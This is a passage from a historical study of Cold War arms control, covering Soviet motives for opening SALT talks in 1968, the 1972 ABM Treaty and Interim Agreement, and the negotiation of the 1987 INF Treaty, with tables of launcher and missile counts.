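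By August they had settled on Geneva. Kosygin (1968), in *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, proposed that talks begin on 30 September and that both governments announce this around 22 August. The CPSU Politburo's *On Cde. A.N. Kosygin's Answer to Johnson's Letter from 30 July 1968* (1968) shows that the Soviet leadership approved the letter on 18 August. By then it had decided to invade Czechoslovakia, and troops crossed the border on the night of 20 August. Johnson called off the announcement. Soviet leaders either expected him to overlook the invasion or cared more about keeping control of Czechoslovakia than about starting the talks on time.

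When Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, Moscow said it was still willing to start talks. This time the Americans delayed, because Nixon wanted to review defence policy first. He also linked progress on arms to Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East, much as Kosygin had linked these issues at Glassboro. The delegations met in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. At the end of that year the Soviet Union had 1,053 ICBMs and the United States had 1,054, but this near-parity does little to explain Soviet motives, since Moscow had been ready to start more than a year earlier with fewer missiles.

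### How close was parity in June 1968?

Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American SALT delegation, writes in *SALT Treaties* that the Soviet Union equivocated until May 1968, when it had numerical parity "in sight". It was still behind the United States at that point. Averaging the year-end counts for 1967 and 1968 gives about 800 Soviet ICBMs, three-quarters of the American number. With submarine missiles included, the Soviet Union had a little over half as many missiles as the United States, and it had less than 30 per cent as many warheads.

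The Soviet Union could, however, be fairly sure of catching up in ICBMs. The United States had stopped at 1,054, the Soviet Union was adding at least 140 a year, and many of the silos that entered service in 1969 were probably under construction when Kosygin wrote his letter. If parity was the condition for talks, the expected balance mattered rather than the balance on the day he wrote.

TIME's *Arms Control* reported in November 1969 that supporters of arms control in the Nixon administration thought Moscow had sought parity to avoid negotiating from weakness. It also cites Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, who believed that no significant gap remained and that this would make it easier to limit the arms race.

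In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union backed down against the United States, which had far more nuclear weapons. Morriss treats that retreat as a main impetus for the Soviet build-up that followed. He quotes Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, telling a party congress in March 1966 that the security of the homeland required "the perfection of nuclear rocket weaponry". Two years into an effort to end the American lead, Brezhnev was unlikely to accept a treaty that preserved it.

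Status mattered too. Morriss argues that the Soviet Union wanted the symbols of parity as well as the weapons, and that an agreement would amount to American recognition of it as a political equal. Brezhnev told the next party congress, in March 1971, that talks could succeed only if the parties gave equal consideration to each other's security and "no one seeks unilateral advantages". Kato Kanji had made a similar claim for Japan in 1921, but his minister overruled him, whereas Brezhnev spoke as head of the party.

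There is also some evidence on the other side. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat whom Nazarkin quotes, recalls that when the talks began, the United States mainly wanted to limit missile defences and the Soviet Union mainly wanted to limit offensive weapons. He says the Soviet preference made sense because the United States still had "a huge advantage" in offensive weapons, while Soviet missile defence was making progress. If other Soviet officials saw the balance as Timerbaev did, Moscow entered the talks believing it was still well behind.

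Parity does not always make a state more willing to compromise. *The New Balance in Asia* attributes both Moscow's increased interest in SALT and a burst of assertiveness in 1968 to the Soviet sense of parity. Soviet officers began to talk of a large conventional war in Europe as a realistic possibility, reasoning that each side's nuclear weapons would deter the other from using its own.

The Soviet Union gave up very little by agreeing to talk. No rule prevented it from building more missiles, and it added some 450 ICBMs between the end of 1968 and the end of 1970. Kosygin's letter of 27 June is therefore evidence about when Moscow would open talks, but Moscow could have sent it while planning to negotiate for years and sign nothing.

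### Missile defence and the Senate vote

On 24 June 1968 the US Senate defeated an attempt to delay funding for the Sentinel missile defense system. Three days later Kosygin accepted talks. This sequence appeals to people who believe in bargaining chips, because the Soviet Union appears to have ignored American requests for years and then agreed as soon as Congress funded the system.

But Kosygin had sent his warmer letter on 21 June, before the vote. Johnson had proposed 1 July as the announcement date, which is a simpler explanation for a firm answer in the last week of June. At most, the vote confirmed a decision that Soviet leaders were already close to making.

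Sentinel itself is harder to dismiss as a reason for the Soviet decision. McNamara had announced it nine months earlier, so the Politburo had had time to consider what an American ABM programme might become. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the value of missile defence around this time. Nazarkin says that American arguments reached them "in the long run", and Garthoff adds that both governments doubted whether the available ABM systems were worth the money. Moscow may have accepted McNamara's reasoning, lost faith in its own system or feared the American one, any of which would have led it to agree to talks.

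The Vietnam War may also have affected the timing. The Office of the Historian says Soviet leaders delayed talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. Neither settlement had been reached by June 1968, so these were not firm conditions. But Johnson had stopped most of the bombing of North Vietnam at the end of March, and peace talks had opened in Paris in May, which made it less embarrassing for Moscow to negotiate with him.

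### MIRVs, money and China

MIRVs are the best argument that the Soviet Union agreed to talks for fear of falling behind. It was about to match the United States in launchers just as the United States was learning to put several warheads on each missile. The first American MIRVed ICBMs went on alert in August 1970 (Norris and Cochran 1997, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*). By the end of 1973 the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 2,700, a gap more than twice that of 1970. A Soviet planner who foresaw this in 1968 had good reason to want limits before it happened.

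It is not clear that any Soviet planner saw American MIRVs as a reason to begin talks. The United States first flight-tested MIRVed missiles in August 1968, after Kosygin had accepted talks, though the programme was already public. The invasion of Czechoslovakia then delayed the talks, which gave the Americans another year to test without limits. Garthoff considers this the delay's only significant harm, since the United States finished the year with a deployable weapon, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and the negotiators then left MIRVs unrestricted. A Soviet government alarmed about MIRVs would have been foolish to risk that delay. Morriss cites scholars who think Moscow hoped SALT would slow American technology. But the weapons they name, such as the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber, belong to the 1970s, so they help explain why the Soviet Union kept negotiating much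 more than why it began.

The cost of the build-up probably explains why the Soviet Union was willing to stop near parity instead of racing on for a clear lead, but it does not explain why Kosygin agreed to talks in 1968 and not in 1967. Morriss gives CIA estimates that military spending took 12 per cent of Soviet output between 1967 and 1977, and that it grew by 15 per cent in 1968, 6 per cent in 1969 and only 1.1 per cent in 1970. At Glassboro, Kosygin said that his government was interested in reducing military expenditure. But the build-up had been a financial burden throughout, and Soviet leaders had kept paying for it. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that American forecasts in the 1960s went wrong because analysts did not recognise how much Moscow would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

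Rivalry with China explains the timing least well. Moscow had been quarrelling with Beijing since about 1960, and China tested its first hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, six days before Kosygin arrived at Glassboro and declined to set a date for talks. Serious fighting on the Sino-Soviet border broke out in March 1969, nine months after he had accepted talks. The fighting may have made Moscow keener to start once Nixon was ready, and Soviet fear of an American partnership with China grew after 1970. Morriss himself concedes that he cannot prove a causal link.

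### What the Soviet evidence can prove

The Soviet documents of August 1968 provide dates and show that the Politburo itself approved the opening of talks. They also show that the Soviet proposal covered offensive and defensive missiles together, with limits first and reductions later. The CPSU Politburo decision is a single sentence confirming Kosygin's letter, with no forecast of the missile balance and no mention of ABMs, MIRVs, China or cost.

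Memoirs give some of the background, but few memoirists were in a position to know why the Politburo changed course. Savel'yev and Detinov, insiders who wrote a detailed account of how Moscow made arms control decisions, took part in the process from 1969, when the leadership set up a commission to supervise the negotiations it had agreed to a year earlier. Nazarkin joined the strategic arms negotiations twenty years later and relies on other people's recollections for the 1960s. Dobrynin was ambassador in Washington at the time and saw the decision from a distance.

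None of this evidence is as direct as Kato Tomosaburo's statement in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with the United States. The argument that Moscow waited for parity rests on the timing, public speeches by Soviet leaders, and what American officials inferred. Waiting for parity is still the best single explanation for the long refusal, because a freeze in 1964 or 1966 would plainly have left the Soviet Union far behind. Sentinel, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris peace talks also help explain why Moscow accepted in 1968.

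### Why Washington wanted talks

The United States asked for talks while it was still far ahead. *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967) records the reason its officials gave NATO allies that March. They argued that if both countries built large ABM systems, they would predictably reach another stalemate at a higher and perhaps more dangerous level, after spending "tens of billions of dollars and rubles". Johnson made a similar case to Kosygin at Glassboro, saying that he had held back from full ABM deployment to give talks a chance and that an agreement would spare him a larger military budget.

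By the time Nixon took office, the American numerical lead was disappearing. Two weeks before the Helsinki meeting, the Pentagon leaked an estimate that the Soviet Union had 1,350 ICBMs in place or in preparation. TIME noted that the United States was still well ahead overall because of its submarines and bombers, but intelligence experts warned that the Soviet Union would eventually pass it in warheads too if the Soviets kept building and the Americans did not. A limit on launchers now suited Washington because it would mostly restrain the Soviet Union, which was adding them.

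Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, summarises recent research on SALT that presents American policy as more competitive than the language of stability suggested. On this reading, Washington wanted to cap Soviet numbers while leaving itself free to compete in advanced technology, where it was strongest. The United States would then have been trying to protect a lead in quality while it lost one in quantity, and its decision to talk would fit both the desire to lock in an advantage and the fear of decline.

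Nixon's officials nevertheless explained their decision in terms of parity. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history, says that the administration joined the talks because strategic parity had arrived. It defines parity as each country's ability to suffer a devastating first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. Two very unequal forces can both meet this standard, and equal forces may fail to meet it if their missiles are easy to destroy. The definition helps explain how officials could speak of parity in 1969, when the Soviet Union had little more than a third as many warheads as the United States. It also weakens the argument from timing, because the Soviet Union may have met the standard well before 1968.

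Nixon spoke of "sufficiency" instead of superiority, but he still compared American and Soviet forces. In *The strategic balance*, part of his 1971 report on foreign policy, he wrote that the United States had been clearly superior until the late 1960s and that Soviet forces now exceeded what deterrence required. The SS-9, a very large ICBM, worried him most, because an improved version might be able to destroy American missiles in their silos. He could not tell whether the Soviet Union wanted only the ability to retaliate, in which case meaningful limits were possible, or the ability to strike first. It had slowed its deployment of new ICBMs in the months before the report. Nixon thought its leaders might have decided they had enough, or might be preparing to introduce a better missile.

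## The 1972 bargain: the ABM Treaty and the missile freeze

On 26 May 1972, in Moscow, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements that make up SALT I. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two small missile-defence sites and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze each country's number of long-range missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for five years, at a higher level for the Soviet Union than for the United States.

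Officials and historians often describe SALT I as a deal between equals. The two forces were roughly equal overall, but only because each country was well ahead in a different area.

### Opposite leads

The Soviet Union led in launchers and was still adding them. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, an American briefing paper of May 1972, put Soviet output at eight or nine missile submarines a year. The United States had 41 such submarines and could not launch a new type before 1978.

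The United States led in warheads because it had been fitting MIRVs to missiles it already had since 1970. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, cites a June 1972 letter in which Alexander Haig, deputy to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, counted about 5,900 American missile warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones. Norris and Cochran's later counts suggest the real lead was wider.

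The United States was also ahead in missile defence. The Soviet Union had a limited system around Moscow. Nixon's Safeguard programme, which replaced Sentinel in 1969, was meant to have up to 12 sites and was far more capable on paper. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American strength in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a system the Soviet Union could not match.

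Each government worried most about the weapons in which the other was gaining. In a note quoted in Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), Nixon told Kissinger that the Soviets had "closed the gap" and that the United States must not let it widen "on the other side". In secret White House recordings from the spring of 1971, cited in Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, Kissinger called Soviet deployments "scary" and predicted a first-strike capability that the United States could not counter in time. Evidence of Soviet fears is more indirect. In January 1970 Kissinger told Nixon that Soviet negotiators had shown concern about Safeguard, according to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents.

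### Why defences feed an offensive race

Interceptors only shoot down other weapons, but they can undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. A country that struck first and destroyed most of its enemy's missiles on the ground might use its interceptors to stop the few launched in return. A rival that saw interceptors being built would add missiles until it was sure that enough would get through.

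McNamara made this argument when he announced Sentinel in 1967. He said a heavy American system would give the Soviet Union a strong motive to build enough offensive weapons "to cancel out our defensive advantage", in the words of the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He privately told President Johnson that if the Soviets reacted this way, a Soviet attack would be no less likely and would do about as much damage as before.

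The attacker also has the easier job. Suppose one side builds 200 interceptors and each stops one warhead. The other side needs 200 more warheads to get back to where it was. It can build 67 new missiles with three warheads each, or put MIRVs on missiles it already has. The defender then wants more interceptors, and so on. Kissinger used the same reasoning in June 1972 to argue for the treaty before Congress.

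### A lead that Congress might not pay for

Nixon and Kissinger did not want the ABM Treaty at first. Nixon had promised conservative voters that he would restore American superiority. In May 1969 Kissinger advised him that a ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike.

Opposition in the Senate changed their position. Opponents of Safeguard thought that it cost too much and would not work, and the Vietnam War had made many of them suspicious of military programmes. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on Senator Margaret Chase Smith's amendment to stop all work on Safeguard, including research. A tied amendment fails, and Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* reported that Smith had already lost when Vice President Spiro Agnew made it 50–51, although *The Purposes of Arms Control* says that his vote broke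 the tie and saved the programme. Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55* records that a milder amendment, which allowed research but barred deployment, failed by 49 votes to 51 the same day. A year later opponents came within five votes of removing $322.2 million for additional sites.

Some of the doubts were well founded. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's own staff, Wayne Smith and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, reported that under the worst Soviet threat forecast for 1979, about ten more of the thousand Minuteman missiles would survive with four Safeguard sites than with no defence. They also thought it "highly unlikely" that Congress would ever fund a defence of cities.

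By the autumn of 1969 Laird and Packard had concluded that they would not get their 12 sites any time soon, so they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. They still had faith in American technology, and when senators seemed willing in the summer of 1970 to pay for more sites around missile fields, both men regretted the low limits that Washington had by then proposed.

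### Moscow changes its mind

Kosygin argued for missile defence at Glassboro in 1967 and refused to discuss limiting it on its own. By early 1970 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was expressing concern that ABM systems were destabilising. That April the United States proposed very low limits, and one version allowed each country a single site to protect its capital. The Soviet delegation quickly accepted the idea. In December Moscow proposed signing an ABM agreement first and leaving offensive weapons for later.

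The Soviet Union wanted limits partly for technical reasons. CIA analysts noted in August 1970 that it had cut back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it had realised that a determined attacker could swamp the system or exhaust its interceptors. The prospect of a better American system gave the Soviets another reason to want limits.

The change in the offensive balance may have mattered at least as much. By the end of 1970 the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles and was building faster, so a treaty on defences alone would have stopped Safeguard but not the Soviet build-up. Nixon therefore refused any ABM agreement that did not also restrain Soviet missiles.

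### From deadlock to the announcement of May 1971

Nixon and Kissinger regarded Safeguard as a bargaining chip, which they would give up only if Moscow limited its missiles. But they had weakened their position by offering the capital-only option. Burr suspects that they expected the Soviet Union to reject it, which would have helped them persuade Congress to approve more sites. Kissinger later told Harold Brown, a member of the American delegation, "I can't understand how it happened that we accepted" the option.

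Some American officials wanted to take the ABM-only deal. They argued that once neither country had defences to overcome, both would feel less pressure to add missiles. Nixon and Kissinger thought the Soviet missile build-up was too fast to leave out of the deal.

On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and offered Dobrynin a trade. The United States would sign a separate ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new ICBM silos until the two countries had agreed on formal limits on offensive weapons. Neither the secretary of state nor the American negotiators knew about the offer. By 10 February Dobrynin had confirmed that the Politburo accepted the offer in principle. Kissinger also agreed, rather casually, to Dobrynin's wish to leave submarine missiles out of the freeze. Other officials were furious when they found out, and the final agreement did cover submarine missiles.

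A Soviet party congress then delayed everything until late April. Meanwhile, the American delegation formally proposed allowing the United States four ABM sites and the Soviet Union one. The Soviet delegates thought this absurd. Nixon knew his negotiators considered the proposal hopeless, but he wanted it to match his budget request and hoped Moscow would worry that Safeguard might grow into a nationwide defence.

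The last dispute was over the order of the agreements. Kissinger wanted a Soviet letter to state that the two sides would conclude both "simultaneously". Dobrynin replied that going back to the Politburo over one word would cause ill will, and Kissinger settled for putting the American understanding on record. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, "together with" it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Within days Soviet negotiators were again proposing to finish the ABM text before discussing the freeze. In response, Kissinger had the American ambassador drag out the Berlin negotiations, in which Moscow wanted a settlement.

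Over the summer the United States reduced its demand from four American sites against one Soviet site to three and then two, while the Soviet side moved to two each. Kissinger admitted to Brown that he had "no military rationale" for the missile-field sites. He held out for them because the administration had asked Congress for the money and because they put pressure on Moscow. The Pentagon then suggested placing thousands of interceptors beside American silos while the Soviet Union kept its one site. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they had decided that Moscow would accept only equality in ABMs. On this weapon, the Soviet Union insisted on parity and got it, although its technology was weaker.

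### What each side could build

The State Department (1972) set out the terms in its letter submitting the agreements to Nixon. Each country could have one ABM site around its capital and another around a field of ICBM silos, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. By Haig's count, 200 interceptors could have stopped about 5 per cent of Soviet missile warheads if none missed. The treaty also restricted radars and banned ABMs based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The United States could finish its site in North Dakota but had to abandon a second one in Montana.

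The Interim Agreement banned construction of new ICBM launchers but let each side complete the silos it had begun. It gave no number for ICBMs, so the Soviet figure below is an American estimate. To go above its starting figure for submarine launchers, a country had to dismantle an old launcher for each new one, either an ICBM launcher of a type first deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. The last two rows of the table assume that each side dismantled only old ICBM launchers.

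| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | 2 | 2 |
| ABM interceptors | 200 | 200 |
| ICBM launchers at signing, finished or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before any replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed after replacement | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| ICBM launchers left after full replacement | 1,000 | about 1,408 |
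| All launchers after full replacement | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

The United States thus accepted about 73 launchers for every 100 Soviet ones. The agreement did not count mobile ICBMs or bombers, in which the United States was stronger. Neither side could convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones such as the Soviet SS-9, but the two delegations never agreed on what made a missile heavy.

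Each country monitored the other with its own satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide what it was doing. Silos and submarines are large enough for this monitoring to work reasonably well.

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in August 1972. Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union cut the limit to one missile defense site each. Congress soon shut down the American site.

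### Why MIRVs stayed out

Neither agreement limited the number of warheads on a missile, which was the largest gap in SALT I, and American officials knew about it. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, argued for a ban on MIRVs. He warned that if you leave some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

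MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. When every missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one of its own missiles for each one it destroys. With three accurate warheads on each, one missile can threaten three silos. The launcher freeze made this worse because it largely fixed the number of targets while the number of warheads kept rising. Cameron notes in *Negotiating Primacy* that Thomas Schelling, whose ideas had inspired many supporters of SALT, recognised this problem.

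Nixon and Kissinger rejected a ban on MIRVs partly because Kissinger thought it would leave the United States with too few warheads to retaliate after a Soviet attack. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add firepower when Congress was reluctant to pay for new missiles. Above all, they were the main American lead. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had "a significant advantage", and that its lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement did. Moscow had little reason to like a ban on testing either, because the Americans had been testing since 1968 and a ban would have left the Soviet Union without a weapon its rival already had.

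Kieninger calls the decision a self-defeating mistake. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Its missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads, so the limits on launchers reassured Americans less. Cameron, in a 2025 article, is less critical of the decision as a competitive move. Soviet MIRVs were less accurate than Washington believed, and by 1980 the Soviet Union kept about 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, mostly in fixed silos, compared with 24 per cent for the United States. This left more of the Soviet force exposed to a first strike. Both judgments can be right, because Kissinger underestimated how fast the Soviet Union would catch up in numbers, but the United States kept much of its lead in quality.

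### Stability or advantage?

The traditional view is that SALT I made both countries safer by keeping both vulnerable. Neither could hope to escape retaliation without nationwide defences, and freezing launchers at roughly similar levels made it hard for either to disarm the other. In 1985 Schelling still thought that the 1972 agreements fitted his idea of arms control and that the process had gone wrong only afterwards.

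The newer histories that see American policy as more competitive rest on internal American papers. John D. Maurer (a different historian from John H. Maurer, who wrote on the Washington conference) sorts the motives into three purposes in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Each rests on a different theory of why wars happen:

- People who blame arms industries and military lobbies want disarmament, to shrink arsenals and weaken the groups that benefit from them.
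- People who blame particular weapons want stability, and try to limit whatever rewards the side that shoots first.
- People who blame aggressive states want advantage, and try to keep those states weaker.

Maurer argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because it served more than one of these purposes. Smith and Secretary of State William Rogers thought missile defences were inherently dangerous and wanted them stopped for good. Laird and Packard wanted a pause. They expected the treaty to hold the Soviet Union back until American technology improved and Congress became more generous. In the 1980s, supporters of disarmament embraced the treaty, arguing that deep cuts in missiles were possible only if neither side had defences.

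The treaty contains concessions to the Pentagon. Smith would have preferred a complete ban on ABMs, which would also have been easier to verify. Instead, the treaty let both countries keep testing fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges and did not forbid research into new kinds. The Americans also insisted, over Soviet objections, on a clause letting either side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. According to *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), Laird told Nixon that under SALT I the United States could "still keep ahead" by making its missiles more accurate.

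Austin Long and Brendan Green, whom Cameron quotes in the 2020 essay, explain why American officials wanted a nuclear advantage when both countries could already destroy each other. They find that policymakers expected the nuclear balance to influence the political choices of allies and rivals. Some also hoped to limit the damage to the United States if war came. Nixon told his National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter".

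The newer histories are persuasive about motives. In May 1969 Kissinger wrote that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best", which is hard to reconcile with a policy aimed only at stability. The omission of MIRVs also suggests that the United States sought an advantage. But the officials who wanted an advantage in ABMs lost most of their battles. They asked for four sites against one, then for interceptors at every silo, and got equal numbers. Maurer's mixed account therefore fits the ABM Treaty better than a purely competitive one, while the Interim Agreement looks more like a bid for advantage.

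### The demand for equal numbers

The unequal launcher limits were hard to defend at home. The day before the signing, Marshall Wright, a White House official who dealt with Congress, predicted that the public would ask why the United States was allowed fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. The true answer was that the Soviet Union was building launchers and the United States was not. Wright thought this would satisfy about 5 per cent of Americans, and that the rest would want to know why the United States had not been building them too.

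Senator Jackson made much the same complaint, and Congress's request for equality followed. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on identical ceilings for SALT II. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives them as a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Washington had accepted unequal launcher numbers in 1972, so parity in launchers cannot have been a condition for that deal. The demand for parity grew out of the reaction to it and became a condition for the next agreement.

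### Fear on the side that was ahead

In 1972 the United States had more warheads, better submarines and better missile-defence technology than the Soviet Union. It still accepted fewer launchers, mainly because it expected to do worse without an agreement. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) estimated that within five years the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern submarines carrying more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement limited it to 62 submarines and 950 missiles, and required it to scrap older launchers to reach those numbers. The United States gave up almost nothing, since it had no new launchers ready to build. The freeze would expire in 1977, about a year before the first new American submarine could be ready.

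The paper conceded that the Soviet Union might not have planned to exceed its current number of ICBMs. If so, Washington gained less than it claimed, and Safeguard was less useful than believers in bargaining chips suppose. But Nixon could not be sure of Soviet plans. He privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the agreement, and Cameron judged in a 2020 essay that it was the best deal available because Congress was hostile to new weapons. American officials remained uneasy. In a formal statement on 9 May 1972, they warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides failed to reach fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years.

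Nixon also had political motives. He was running for re-election during an unpopular war and wanted credit as a peacemaker. Weeks before the summit he told Kissinger he "couldn't care less" about SALT, though a year earlier he had called it "enormously important" and predicted it would have a great effect in Washington. Politics helps explain why he wanted a success by the summer of 1972, but not why he insisted on a missile freeze when Moscow was offering an ABM treaty without one.

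As in 1921, the United States bargained with weapons that Congress might never have paid for. This time the doubts were public. Soviet leaders could read about the 50–50 vote in the newspapers, but they still accepted a freeze in return for limits on Safeguard. American leaders accepted limits on launchers, where they were falling behind, and on missile defences, where they doubted that they could use their lead. They refused limits on MIRVs, where they were ahead and expected to stay ahead.

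## The INF and START treaties: agreements with a weakening rival, 1979–1991

In 1972 American officials feared that the Soviet Union would outbuild them. By the mid-1980s Soviet leaders had more reason to worry, because their economy was slowing and they lagged in computing and electronics. They then signed two treaties in which they gave up more than the United States did. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many as the United States. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, halved the Soviet force of heavy ICBMs.

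If states accept arms limits when they are losing, the INF and START treaties should be examples. They are also the usual evidence for the American belief that building weapons makes a rival agree to limits.

### A Soviet lead in Europe

SALT did not cover missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In 1976 the Soviet Union began replacing its older missiles of this kind with the SS-20, a mobile missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres and three warheads instead of one. Morriss counts 81 SS-20s in the western Soviet Union by December 1979 and 405 in all by the time of the INF Treaty.

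This build-up seems to have owed little to strategy. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* cites Vitaly Kataev, who worked on the defence industry for the party's Central Committee. He said that a handful of men in charge of defence and arms production had made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories.

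On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, and to offer Moscow talks at the same time (NATO, 1979). Any limits would have to be equal for the two superpowers. The Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in intercontinental weapons, and NATO had no land-based missiles in Europe to match the Soviet SS-20. Ministers feared that a growing Soviet lead in medium-range weapons would make NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons in Europe's defence less believable.

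By November 1981 American officials put the Soviet advantage in medium-range nuclear forces at six to one, while Soviet officials said there was rough parity. Much of the difference between these estimates came from 263 British and French missiles and bombers, which only the Soviet side counted. The two governments also disagreed about which aircraft to include and how fast the Soviet Union was scrapping its older missiles. But the eventual treaty counted only American and Soviet land-based missiles of this range, of which the Soviet Union had hundreds in 1979 and the United States had none.

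### From the zero option to the walkout

The Soviet Union first refused to talk unless NATO cancelled its decision, then dropped that condition in July 1980. On 18 November 1981, shortly before formal negotiations began, President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and their predecessors. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the Soviet Union instead proposed limiting each side to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft, counting British and French forces in the Western total, and allowing no new American missiles in Europe.

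In July 1982, the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out their own compromise during a walk in the woods. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. An American launcher carried four single-warhead cruise missiles and an SS-20 carried three warheads, so the United States would have had 300 warheads and the Soviet Union 225. Kvitsinsky was evidently willing to accept fewer warheads to keep out the Pershing II, which could hit the western Soviet Union within four to eight minutes of launch. Both governments rejected the deal. That December, the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only 162 SS-20s in Europe, to match the British and French forces.

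The American missiles began to arrive in November 1983. On 23 November the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks, and Moscow soon suspended the negotiations on strategic and conventional forces as well. The Soviet Union built more SS-20 bases in 1984 than in any other year.

In January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed to restart arms talks. Space weapons were probably an important reason for the Soviet return. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop missile defences partly based in space, and a year later Konstantin Chernenko, Andropov's successor, proposed a treaty to keep weapons out of space. The new talks covered space and defensive weapons as well as intermediate-range and strategic missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival can't explain the decision to return, because he did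 not become Soviet leader until March 1985.

### How Moscow came to accept zero

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000, beginning with American and Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe and half of all strategic weapons. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. His officers expected Washington to reject it, but if Washington accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev's spokesman, Andrei Grachev, later compared the officers to the Americans who had drafted the zero option, also expecting a refusal.

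Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the people who wrote it did. He met Reagan at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, and they agreed to remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. But Gorbachev insisted on a package that also confined SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

Four months later Gorbachev dropped the link to SDI, as his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged in a memorandum of 25 February 1987. *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, summarises Yakovlev's reasoning, which dealt mostly with American politics and little with Soviet security. He argued that the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, that time was running out before Reagan left office, and that a bold offer might still produce a treaty. The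 Politburo agreed the next day. According to an excerpt from the minutes published by the Archive, Yegor Ligachev, later a critic of the treaty, argued that giving up medium-range missiles would not weaken Soviet defences and would win over public opinion.

In April Shultz pressed Gorbachev to include shorter-range missiles too, in particular the new SS-23. Soviet tests had given it a range of only 400 kilometres, which should have put it outside the treaty. The United States had no missiles of this class in service, but Shultz claimed the right to build as many as the Soviet Union had. Gorbachev gave way. Akhromeyev, who opposed the concession, joined the meeting only after it had moved on to strategic weapons. He later wrote that Gorbachev and the new foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had left him out on purpose. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime".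 In May a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow, which gave Gorbachev a reason to replace Sokolov.

In July Gorbachev agreed to give up both classes of missile worldwide, including the SS-20s in Asia. He and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

| Missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty | Soviet Union | United States |
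|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter range (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

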